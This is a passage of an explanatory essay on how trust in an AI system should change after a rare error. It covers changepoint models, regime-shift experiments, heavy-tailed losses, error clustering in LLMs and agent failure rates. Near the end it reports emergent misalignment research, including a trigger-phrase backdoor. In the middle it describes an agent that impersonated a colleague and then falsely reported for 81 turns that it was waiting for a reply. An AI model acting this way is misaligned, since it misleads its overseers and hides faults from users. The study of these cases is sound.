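The filter assumes that the user knows how often a faulty system errs. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives a method that doesn't need this assumption. It treats a series of observations as stretches separated by changepoints, each stretch with its own parameters. After every observation, the algorithm updates the probability of each possible "run length", the time since the last changepoint. At each step, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. A hazard function gives the chance of a drop, which may depend on the current run length. If the chance is constant, it has the same role as the switching probability.

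For each run length, the algorithm makes a prediction using only the data from that run. It then averages the predictions, weighting each by the probability of its run length. In one example, a robot must navigate using past sensor data even though someone may since have closed a door or moved the furniture. The three sets of real data used to test the algorithm include the dates of British coal-mining explosions that killed ten or more men between 1851 and 1962.

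To apply the method to a system's error record, suppose the user starts with a uniform prior over error rates, and after each use there is a 0.3% chance that the system gets a new rate, drawn from the same prior. After 99 successes, the predicted chance of failure is about 1.3%. An error on the next use raises it to about 13%, compared with 2.0% in the Beta model without changes. After that error, the probability that the system has changed is only about one in four. But if it has changed, the user has very little data about its new rate, and most of that data is the error.

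The two-regime filter is a simple hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state can change from step to step and affects what an observer sees. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) notes that the run-length calculation is essentially the same as the standard one for such models. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* derives an update rule for a source of data that can switch in either direction. If the faulty system in the main example also had a 0.3% chance of recovering after each use, the predicted chance of failure immediately after the error would drop only from 22.6% to 22.5%.

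### People learn faster when the world is changeable

Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with a delta rule, in which the learner moves a prediction some fraction of the way towards each outcome. This fraction is the learning rate. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* includes a delta rule among its models of how people judge automation, alongside the Beta model, in which reliability never changes. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, a user's trust drops from 99% to 89% after one error, however long the system's record. Their trust also moves a tenth of the way towards every other outcome, including those that give no sign that the system has changed.

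A better learner adjusts its learning rate. Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues report in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007) that people estimated how changeable the rewards in a task were and adjusted their decisions accordingly. A Bayesian learner that tracked this changeability predicted their choices slightly better than a model with one fixed learning rate per person (87% against 85%).

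The rate can also rise after a single surprise. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* uses a model of a task in which people predict a series of numbers whose average sometimes jumps. The learning rate in this model is

α = Ω + (1−Ω) × τ

where Ω is the probability that a change has just happened and τ measures how uncertain the learner already was about the average. If Ω is 75%, the learner moves at least three quarters of the way from the old prediction to the new outcome. Earlier work had found that this model captured key aspects of people's performance on the task. Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, found that a mixture of a few simple delta rules could come close to the full Bayesian calculation and also matched human performance on a task of this kind.

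People can therefore learn in roughly the way that a changing world requires, which includes reacting strongly to one surprising outcome. Change-point models produce the same pattern. *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* describes updating in these models as low while the regime seems stable and rising abruptly when the evidence for a change is strong enough. This does not show that people react by the right amount.

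### People pay too little attention to the system behind the signal

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested how strongly people react in three experiments. A computer drew balls from a mostly red urn and, before any draw, could switch permanently to a mostly blue one. In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago each watched 18 series of ten balls. After every ball, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more for accurate estimates.

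The researchers varied two features of the urns and always told participants their values. The switching probability was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% per draw. The second feature was how diagnostic each ball was, meaning how far its likelihood ratio lay from one. A blue ball was 1.5, 3 or 9 times as probable from the blue urn as from the red one. In the most diagnostic condition, the red urn held 90% red balls and the blue urn 90% blue balls.

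Both features should make a great difference. In an earlier chapter, *Understanding under- and over-reaction* (2003), Massey and Wu work out the correct answers after a red ball followed by two blue ones:

| | 2% switching probability | 20% switching probability |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy signal (ratio 1.5) | 10% | 63% |
| Precise signal (ratio 9) | 67% | 97% |

Their system neglect hypothesis is that people react mainly to the balls they see and pay too little attention to the system that produced them. Someone who answered 50% in all four cases would overreact when the signal was noisy and the urn rarely switched, and underreact in the other three cases, most of all when the signal was precise and switches were common.

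The results fitted this pattern. To measure reactions fairly, Massey and Wu took each person's previous estimate as the prior and calculated how far Bayes' rule would have moved it. After a blue ball, the correct median revision was 5.6 percentage points in the noisiest, most stable condition and 23.1 points in the most precise, least stable one. The actual revisions were 2.2 and 11.6 points. People reacted too little in both conditions, but the shortfall was larger in the second, where a larger reaction was right.

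By the median, people underreacted relative to Bayes' rule in 11 of the 12 conditions. The 2003 chapter uses averages for the same experiment and reports overreaction in six conditions and underreaction in six. The system-neglect hypothesis fits either result, because it predicts only in which conditions people will react more strongly relative to Bayes' rule.

Random mistakes could produce a similar pattern. When the correct answer is close to 100%, for instance, most mistakes will be too low. In a second experiment with 32 students, Massey and Wu therefore chose series of six balls for which the correct final answer was always about 40%, 50% or 60%. People still gave higher estimates when the balls looked like signs of a switch but the system made one unlikely than when the reverse was true. For 29 of the 32 students, most comparisons between conditions went in the predicted direction.

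In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They changed their predictions on 16.1% of occasions, when they should have done so on 11.3%. A person should start predicting blue once a switch is more likely than not. In the most stable and noisiest condition, people first did so when the chance of a switch averaged only 11%. In the least stable and most precise condition, they waited until it was 90%.

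### Whether practice helps

Participants in these experiments faced a new combination of features in every series, which may have made learning hard. Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, gave each of 240 students 20 series from a single system. After each series, the computer showed them when the switch had happened. Practice reduced system neglect only modestly. In the last four series, 40 of the 48 comparisons between conditions still went in the predicted direction. Over the whole experiment, participants earned 14.7% less than someone using Bayes' rule would have.

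People learned mostly when the signals were precise. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to consistent feedback, since a way of reacting that worked well in one series of precise signals usually worked well in the others. When the signals were noisy, the best reaction to one series could do badly in the next, so people had little to learn from.

Wang, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, repeated the task while scanning participants' brains with functional MRI. Their main experiment had 30 participants. On average, people treated a switching probability of 1% as if it were 3.7%, and one of 10% as if it were 6.5%. They treated a ball with a likelihood ratio of 9 as if the ratio were only 3.5, and one with a ratio of 1.5 as if it were about 2. The two distortions were unrelated across participants, so people who greatly overestimated how often a stable system changed did not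 also tend to misjudge the evidence from the balls. Consistent with this, people's sensitivity to the switching probability and to the strength of the signal corresponded to activity in different brain networks.

The cause of these distortions is less certain. A reviewer of the final version, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, suggested that people might simply pull each value towards the average of the values in the experiment, or shift their reported probabilities towards 50%. Wang and colleagues replied that the 2005 study had addressed such explanations by using medians and matching the correct answers. The cause matters for AI systems because, if people pull values towards an average, the size of their mistake depends on which other systems they have in mind.

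### A rare error is a precise signal from a stable system

A rare error by a usually reliable AI system falls outside the two conditions for which Massey and Wu's results are best known. The system is stable, which favours overreaction. But if a sound system almost never makes such an error, the error is also a precise signal, which favours underreaction. The closest condition in their first experiment combined a 2% switching probability with a likelihood ratio of 9.

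The system-neglect hypothesis doesn't predict whether people should overreact or underreact there, because the two distortions work against each other. The net effect can depend on how many signals a person has seen. Suppose someone makes the average distortions Wang and colleagues found, treating a 1% switching probability as 3.7% and a ratio of 9 as 3.5. After a long run of red balls, a single blue one should raise the probability of a switch to 9%, but this person would overreact and put it at 16%. After three blue balls in a row, they would underreact, putting the probability at 76% when the correct answer is 90%.

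Li and colleagues' experiment offers some direct evidence about the stable, precise condition. Participants there earned almost as much as Bayes' rule would have earned them, and they improved with practice. The condition was not among those with the largest overreactions or the largest underreactions. (Earnings are a forgiving measure in this case, because a wide range of reactions to the balls would have earned nearly the same amount.)

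Even this condition is far from the example of a rare error, in which an error has a likelihood ratio of 300 and the switching probability is 0.3%. Both figures are well outside the range that any of these experiments covered. Two large mistakes could also cancel out. A user who took the ratio to be 100 and the switching probability to be 0.9% would put the chance of a change at 76%, almost exactly the correct answer. The experiments therefore can't show whether a sharp loss of trust after a rare error is reasonable or an overreaction.

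Massey and Wu's findings bear more directly on systems that make errors regularly. Suppose that a chatbot normally gets 10% of its answers wrong, would get 20% wrong if it had changed, and has a 0.3% chance of changing after each use. After a run of good answers, one error should raise the predicted chance that the next answer is wrong only from 10.3% to 10.6%. The system is stable and the signal is noisy, and Massey and Wu found that people were most prone to see a change that had not happened under these conditions. A user who gives up on the chatbot after that error because they think it has got worse is probably overreacting.

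Massey and Wu also told participants exactly how often the urn switched and how diagnostic each ball was, but a user of an AI system has to estimate both, often from very little information. So two users who apply the same filter correctly can react very differently to the same error. After the error, one who thinks the system changes once in 333 uses should expect it to fail 22.6% of the time, while one who thinks it changes once in 10,000 uses should expect 2.8%.

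## What if one error can do more harm than all the earlier ones together?

The models of hidden faults and regime shifts count errors but don't account for how bad they are. One wrong answer may waste a few seconds while another bankrupts a company. In an extreme case from banking, the large American "money center" banks lost more money in 1982 than they had made in their entire history, according to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020). When a system's errors can do this much harm, a single one may show how bad they can get, even if it hardly changes the estimate of how often they happen.

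### Losses with a Pareto tail

A distribution has a heavy tail (or fat tail) when extreme values are so likely that a single one can outweigh all the others together. Taleb illustrates this with pairs of people. If two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, both are most likely about 2.05 metres tall. If two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, one of them most likely has nearly all of it.

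The standard example of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If L is the smallest possible loss, the probability that a loss exceeds x is

(L/x)^α

for any x above L. The number α is the tail index, and the lower it is, the heavier the tail. When α is 2, doubling the size of a loss always divides its probability by four, however large it already is. In a normal distribution, large values become rare much faster. The chance of exceeding three standard deviations is about 1 in 740, but the chance of exceeding six is about one in a billion.

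When losses have a heavy tail, the worst loss so far is a poor guide to the worst loss to come. Taleb gives the example of engineers designing flood defences for the highest flood on record. That flood must have exceeded the previous record, so the same method would have failed to anticipate it. Averages are also unreliable. In the distribution behind the saying that 20% of people own 80% of the land, about 92% of observations fall below the true average. Taleb calculates that it takes about 100 billion observations to estimate this average as precisely as 30 observations would estimate the average of a normal distribution.

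### One loss a thousand times the minimum

A user who doesn't know α can learn about it from the size of each loss. A convenient prior is a Gamma distribution, a curve over all positive values of α whose height is proportional to

α^(a−1) × e^(−bα)

and whose mean is a/b. If x is the size of a loss as a multiple of the minimum, Bayes' rule multiplies the curve's height by α × e^(−α ln x), where ln is the natural logarithm. This adds one to a and ln x to b, so a works like a count of losses and b like the total of their logarithms. The predicted chance that the next loss is at least x times the minimum is

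(b / (b + ln x))^a

Suppose the user starts with a = 3 and b = 1 and then sees 20 losses whose logarithms add up to 20/3, or about 6.7. A typical loss is about 1.4 times the minimum. Now a is 23 and b is about 7.7, so the mean of α is still 3.0. The next loss is 1,000 times the minimum. Its logarithm is 6.9, slightly more than the logarithms of the earlier 20 combined.

| | Before the large loss | After it |
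|---|---|---|
| Mean of the tail index α | 3.0 | 1.65 |
| Predicted median of the next loss (multiple of the minimum) | 1.26 | 1.53 |
| Chance that the next loss is at least 1,000 times the minimum | 4 in 10 million | 9 in 100,000 |

Another loss of this size now seems about 240 times as likely as before. The jump is so large because the earlier losses gave little information about the tail, and α could plausibly have been anywhere between 1.9 and 4.3. Within that range, the chance of a loss at least twice the minimum varies only from 5% to 27%, but the chance of one at least 1,000 times the minimum varies by a factor of about 20 million.

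This is still not a collapse of trust. If 1% of uses end in an error, the chance that the next use causes such a loss has risen from about four in a billion to just under one in a million. The user has no reason to expect errors more often, but does have reason to expect more harm from them, which matters when deciding whether to rely on the system.

A longer record would also make the update smaller. If the large loss came after 200 losses of the same typical size instead of 20, it would lower the mean of α only from 3.0 to 2.7 and make another such loss about five times as likely.

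### Why the expected loss is infinite

For a known α above one, the expected loss is α/(α−1) times the minimum loss, or 1.5 times the minimum when α is 3. If α is one or less, the expected loss is infinite, and occasional enormous losses keep pushing up the average of the recorded losses as the record grows. The Gamma prior gives some probability to every positive range of α, including values below one, so the user's overall expected loss is infinite too.

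The expected loss was already infinite before the first observation, and no finite number of small losses could have made it finite. The large loss raised the probability that α is one or less from about six in a million, after the first 20 losses, to 1.4%.

Real losses usually have a limit, such as the total value of the company that suffers them. A cap on the loss makes the expected loss finite, but the answer can then depend on the cap:

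| Largest possible loss (multiple of the minimum) | Expected loss before | Expected loss after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 1 million | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 1 billion | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| 1 trillion | 1.6 | 25 |

Before the large loss, the user could ignore the cap on the worst case. Afterwards, two users with the same prior and the same record could disagree widely about the expected harm, just because they set different caps. The expected harm from an error less than doubles with a cap of 1,000, but rises about 16-fold with a cap of a trillion.

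### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman found a similar problem in the economics of climate change. He asked how much people today should give up to have one more unit of consumption in the distant future. In his model, they do not know how widely future economic growth might vary and must estimate that variation from limited observations.

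If growth is normally distributed but its spread is uncertain, the predicted distribution has heavy tails. As outcomes get worse, their probability falls as a power of their size, while the value of extra consumption to the people who suffer them rises exponentially. The rise in value always outweighs the fall in probability, so the expected value of extra future consumption is infinite, however many observations people have.

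The Pareto example has the same structure. If t is the logarithm of a loss, the predicted chance of a larger loss shrinks like a power of t, while the loss, e^t, grows exponentially.

Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption to get a finite answer. This minimum depends on how much society would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. His "dismal theorem" shows that the value of extra future consumption still grows without limit as the amount society would pay rises. He argues that other ways of removing the infinity have the same weakness, because they leave a large number that depends on limits nobody really understands. The exception is when people have good independent reasons to believe that the total damage is limited, for example because a risk affects only a small part of their wealth. Most everyday software falls under this exception because its faults do limited damage, such as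 when a calendar app makes someone miss a meeting.

William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude many uncertain situations. He argues in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem requires both heavy tails and a utility function (a measure of how good outcomes are) that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such a function would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however tiny its chance of hitting the Earth. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic, since societies tolerate very small risks of disaster when preventing them is ruinously expensive.

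Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered that his argument does not depend on this particular mathematics. He added that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in his own climate models, so if that function gives extreme results, the conclusions from those models also depend on an uncertain choice of function. Limiting each person's utility may not solve the problem either. Millner shows that some ways of combining individual utilities can make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even when it is not infinitely bad for any individual, a result he considers counterintuitive.

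Nordhaus gives a practical way to check how much the tail matters, using the example of how far from an earthquake fault people may build. Planners could start with earthquakes that have at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then repeat the analysis with rarer and rarer ones. If the best distance soon stops changing, they can ignore the extremes. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, no distance is best. A user can vary the cap on losses in the same way. If the decision to rely on a system stays the same for every plausible cap, the infinite expectation has no practical importance.

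Nordhaus adds that a disaster may be irrelevant to a choice if none of the options would prevent it. Similarly, a possible loss counts against a system only if giving up the system would make that loss less likely. For example, a company doesn't reduce its risk by replacing its software with an equally risky manual process.

### Why a calm record cannot establish a thin tail

Taleb argues that one extreme event can rule out a thin-tailed distribution, but a calm record can't rule out a heavy-tailed one unless the observer understands very well how the data arise. He compares this to the way a criminal can pretend to be honest more easily than an honest person can pretend to be a criminal.

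Suppose the user compares the Pareto distribution with α at 3 to a thin-tailed exponential distribution with the same minimum and average. A loss of at least 1,000 times the minimum has a probability of one in a billion under the Pareto distribution, and less than one in 10^800 under the exponential. After one such loss, even a user who was almost certain that the tail was thin should abandon that belief. But 20 losses that came from the exponential distribution would typically favour the exponential over the Pareto by only about 2 to 1.

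A few thousand ordinary losses would be enough to tell these two distributions apart, because they also differ in how often they produce small and medium-sized losses. The second half of Taleb's claim is strongest when only the rare losses differ. Suppose one loss in 10,000 comes from a separate, heavy-tailed source, and the rest are harmless. A user who sees 1,000 harmless losses in a row should lower the odds that this source exists by only about 10%.

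The argument holds only if the extreme event is real. Taleb himself recommends checking for a "bad print", the traders' term for a false price caused by a clerical mistake or computer glitch. Ruling out a thin tail also doesn't establish how heavy the tail is. In the Pareto example, plausible values of α after the large loss range from about 1.1 to 2.4.

Taleb illustrates the asymmetry with the Argentine stock market, which fell very sharply on 12 August 2019. One such day can suddenly lower an estimate of the tail index, but Taleb says that raising it again would take a "long, long time". Recovery is faster in the Pareto model than he suggests. After the loss of 1,000 times the minimum, about 50 further losses of the usual size would bring the predicted chance of another such loss back down to 4 in 10 million. The model assumes that the same index governs small and large losses, so every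 small loss is evidence that large ones are rare.

### How one crisis can change beliefs for decades

Without that assumption, an extreme event can affect beliefs for much longer. *The Tail that Wags the Economy* (Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran, 2015) uses this lasting effect to explain why the American economy did not return to its earlier trend after the 2008 financial crisis. In its model, people don't know how likely large economic shocks are, so each year they re-estimate the whole distribution from the data since 1950, using a smoothed histogram. Each new observation raises the estimated probability of outcomes close to it and slightly lowers the probability of all others.

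The main shocks in the model are changes in the value of firms' capital. Based on data up to 2007, people would have seen almost no chance of capital losing more than a tenth of its value in a year. After the bad years of 2008 and 2009, they would have put the chance at about 2.5%. The higher estimate makes lending to firms look riskier, so firms face higher borrowing costs and invest less.

Kozlowski and colleagues calculate that this change in beliefs makes output 10.6% lower in the long run, with capital falling by 15% and labour by 7.5%. Actual output in 2014 was about 12% below its pre-crisis trend. In a version of the model where people already knew the true distribution, and so learned nothing from the crisis, the economy gradually recovered.

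Quiet years only slowly reduce the estimated chance of a crisis. Veldkamp (2019) explains in *Beliefs, Tail Risk, and Secular Stagnation* that ten years without another crisis is consistent with crises happening once in 50 years. When Kozlowski and colleagues simulated a future in which crises were almost impossible, their results for output over the following decades barely changed. Smaller shocks had little lasting effect on beliefs, because people had already seen many of them. Adding an earlier crisis like the Great Depression to the data made the effect of 2008 only modestly less persistent.

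The size of the effect depends on the economic model, which Kozlowski and colleagues chose partly because modest changes in disaster risk have large effects in it. They also acknowledge that share and bond prices after the crisis fit their explanation but do not distinguish it from others. Their result does show that a lasting loss of confidence can come from ordinary statistical estimation, without any overreaction to the event.

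A user of an automated system who simply counts disasters has seen one disaster in 21 errors and puts the chance that the next error is a disaster at 4.8%. After 50 more ordinary errors, that estimate is still 1.4%, while the Pareto model's estimate has returned to 4 in 10 million. The Pareto model is more suitable if small and large errors have the same causes, because small errors are then evidence about large ones. If disasters have their own causes, counting them separately makes more sense, although an estimate based on one event is very imprecise.

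### When an outlier should count for less

Heavy tails can also be a reason to react less to an extreme event. A commuter may want to know how much later they usually arrive than a route planner predicts. Accidents, road closures and bad weather can cause long delays on any journey, so one very late arrival may be weak evidence about the planner.

Suppose the commuter thinks the typical delay is zero, give or take a minute (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one minute). If the noise is also normal, with a standard deviation of three minutes, Bayes' rule moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new delay. If the noise instead follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, large delays move the estimate much less. The table assumes that half of the Cauchy noise falls within three minutes of zero.

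| Delay on the latest journey | Rise in the estimated typical delay with normal noise | Rise with Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 18 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 11 seconds |
| 60 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 seconds |

With Cauchy noise, the commuter should learn less from a delay of an hour than from one of three minutes. Under normal noise, a 60-minute delay is about 740 times as probable if the typical delay is one minute as if it is zero, so it is strong evidence that the planner is usually late. Under Cauchy noise, this likelihood ratio is only about 1.03, because a delay that large must come almost entirely from the noise in either case.

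*On the concentration of large deviations for fat tailed distributions* (2012) argues that when the average of many observations is far from what a theory predicts, the likely explanation depends on the distribution's tails. If the tails are thin, the theory probably has the wrong distribution. If they are heavy, a better explanation is that one unusual observation accounts for the whole difference and the others are normal. A commuter whose average delay has jumped should therefore check whether one journey caused it before concluding that the planner has got worse.

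The commuter and the user who updates the Pareto distribution reach different conclusions because the commuter wants to know about typical performance, while the other user wants to know how bad the worst errors could be. In the Pareto example, the loss that made another disaster 240 times as likely raised the predicted median loss only from 1.26 to 1.53 times the minimum. Someone who cares about the ordinary inconvenience of errors can therefore almost ignore a loss that someone who has to pay for the damage must take seriously.

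Taleb therefore objects to statistical methods that remove outliers or reduce their influence. An estimate that doesn't change after an extreme event may be stable only because it contains no information about such events. This is a good objection to estimates of expected harm, but not to estimates of a typical value. The cause of the outlier also matters. If a road accident caused the delay, another route planner might have done no better. But if the planner caused the harm by sending the commuter onto a closed mountain road, the commuter should count it even if such mistakes are rare.

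Taleb also argues that psychologists often call people irrational about rare events because the psychologists consider only how probable the events are and not how much harm they can do. His argument does not excuse the people who abandoned the statistical model in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, because even the worst possible error in the admissions task could cost them only a dollar.

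## Do the errors of AI systems come in clusters, regimes and heavy tails?

A sharp loss of trust is easier to justify if AI systems' errors come in bursts, if the systems change without warning, or if a few errors cause most of the harm. Researchers have tested for bursts directly in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The evidence on unannounced changes comes mostly from companies' reports about their own failures, and the evidence on severity is limited.

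### One error can make the next more likely

An LLM produces each answer from everything earlier in the conversation, including its own mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's mistakes lead it to make more. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts when it had to answer without reasoning first.

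Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one slip did not make every later turn count as an error. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning, and making the models larger did not remove it. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but got worse as the share of errors rose. One possible reason is that LLMs learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so after many wrong sums they are likely to produce another.

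Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found a similar effect in 11 models designed to reason at length before answering. They showed each model a wrong solution to a problem, told it to check that solution, and then asked for a new one. They used only problems that good open models sometimes, but not always, solved. For most open models, accuracy on the maths problems fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. The table covers 13 problems from a 2025 maths competition, with 16 attempts at each.

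| Model | Correct with no draft | Correct after one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro took only the four sets of maths problems, and lost at most about six points on any of them. Warning the open models that the draft was wrong did not generally fix the problem. In a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written from scratch were.

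The two studies give conflicting evidence on whether reasoning protects a model. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. But Qwen3-32B lost 24 points in the table above. The tasks may explain the difference. In the running-sum task, the wrong answers were bare numbers, and the models' reasoning did not refer back to them. Cheng and colleagues gave the model a complete wrong argument about the same problem and told it to engage with that argument. Reasoning may help mainly when the model can start afresh.

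A third study, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026), covers more models and longer answers. It tested 55 models on six kinds of task, each with a single correct answer made up of many small items. When 15% of a model's earlier items were wrong, only about half of its next items were right. Both reasoning models and ordinary ones did worse after earlier mistakes.

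This pattern doesn't prove that one error causes another, because a weak model or a hard problem would produce errors both early and late. Amit and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which the model replaced each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, and C with G). The right answer for each letter doesn't depend on the earlier answers, so the researchers could change those answers and see what the model did next. Making correct letters wrong lowered the next letter's chance of being right by an average of 23 percentage points, while correcting wrong letters raised it by 12 points. The accuracy of the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as the accuracy of the last ten letters.

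Those averages come from edits that often changed many letters. Over the whole range of edits, each additional wrong letter per hundred lowered the chance that the next letter would be right by only about 0.4 percentage points. The relationship is not linear, so the first error may do more damage. A single slip in a long answer therefore seems to cause few further errors by itself. It can still indicate that the problem is too hard for the model, which would be a better reason to distrust the rest of the answer.

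Errors cluster within a session, strongly in some open models and only slightly in the best proprietary models that Cheng and colleagues tested. Those models date from 2025 and are no longer the strongest. The clustering depends on what remains in the model's context. Accuracy improved when Sinha and colleagues removed older turns, so a user who has just seen an error may do better to start a new conversation than to argue with the model in the old one. Starting over may not help if the model is part of an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, and the agent keeps a permanent memory. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) deals with agents that store past experience and can reproduce old errors in later tasks.

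### Whether agents notice their mistakes

An early error matters less if the agent corrects it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically entered about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool noticed a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

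In one case they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. A user who saw only the first mistake would have been right to expect nothing useful from the rest of the run.

These runs all failed, however, so they leave out cases where an agent recovered and finished the job. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents that had already recovered from one error went on to recover from 57% of later errors, and from 76% of those of the same type as the first. *World Model Science* (2026) similarly describes agents' mistaken beliefs in simulated physical tasks as "shallow and recoverable". But agents can also repeat a failed action without learning much from it. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that agents retried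 the same failed tool after about 47% of errors, in both successful and failed runs.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer errors, but that the errors they do make lie deeper in the reasoning and are harder for the model to find by itself. If so, an uncorrected error by a very good model is more likely to affect the rest of the task than one by a weaker model.

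### Does the failure rate fall as tasks get longer?

Research on agents uses a model similar to the independent-trial model. The research organisation METR measures how long a task an agent can complete, defining length as the time a skilled human would need. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute of such a task, called the hazard rate, stays the same however far it has got.

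If the hazard rate is constant, the probability of success decays exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR had estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would allow. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%.

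Ord changed his mind about AI agents in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution. In this model the chance of success on a task of length t is

exp(−(t/λ)^k)

where λ sets the overall timescale and k sets how the hazard rate changes. A k of 1 gives Ord's original model, and a lower k means that the hazard rate falls with time. Hamilton's estimates were significantly below 1 for every AI model, at around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, the hazard rate falls by about 24% each time the length doubles, and with k at 0.37, by about 35%. Newer models had lower hazard rates overall, but their k had hardly changed.

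A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard rate fall even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works, as Ord pointed out in his original paper. Suppose half the tasks are hard, and the agent has a constant 5% chance of failing in each minute of a hard task and a constant 0.5% chance in each minute of an easy one. In the first minute, the average chance of failure is 2.75%. After an hour, the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so about 94% of the tasks still running are easy and the average has dropped to about 0.8%.

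This is the hidden-fault model again, with task difficulty in place of a system defect. If the agent fails in the first minute, there is a 91% chance that the task was hard. If it fails after an hour, the chance is only about 38%, because few attempts at hard tasks last that long. In both cases the failure is stronger evidence about this kind of task than about the agent in general.

Differences in task difficulty can reverse a result in real data too. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares 19 coding agents, over 9,374 runs according to *Failure as a Process* (2026). Earlier studies had found that failed runs were longer than successful ones, but among different agents' runs on the same task, the successful ones are longer. Long runs had looked like a sign of failure because harder tasks take more steps.

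For a user worried about rare errors, the choice of curve matters more than the falling hazard rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. The Weibull fits the data about equally well, but Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. He slightly prefers the Weibull, but concludes that nobody knows the length of task that agents can complete 99% of the time.

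If an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours, a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 puts its 99% horizon at about 31 seconds. Another curve makes the 99% horizon 20 times as long, or about ten minutes. On a ten-minute task, the agent would fail about 6% of the time on the first curve and 1% on the second. If a faulty agent would fail 30% of such tasks, one failure multiplies the odds of a fault by about 5 in the first case and 30 in the second. The user can't tell how surprising the error is without knowing the ordinary error rate, which is hard to estimate from data centred on a 50% success rate.

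### A single cause for many kinds of misbehaviour

Errors can also cluster because they share a cause inside the model. The clearest evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code without mentioning the security flaws. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

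A model trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class did not become hostile. The researchers also trained a version on examples that contained insecure code only when the request included a particular phrase. This version seemed normal unless the phrase was present, so a user who never typed it could see a long run of good answers without learning anything about the fault.

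In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers later looked for the common cause inside such models and found a pattern of internal activity associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made a model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore an affected model, so a fault of this kind can be broad and still easy to repair.

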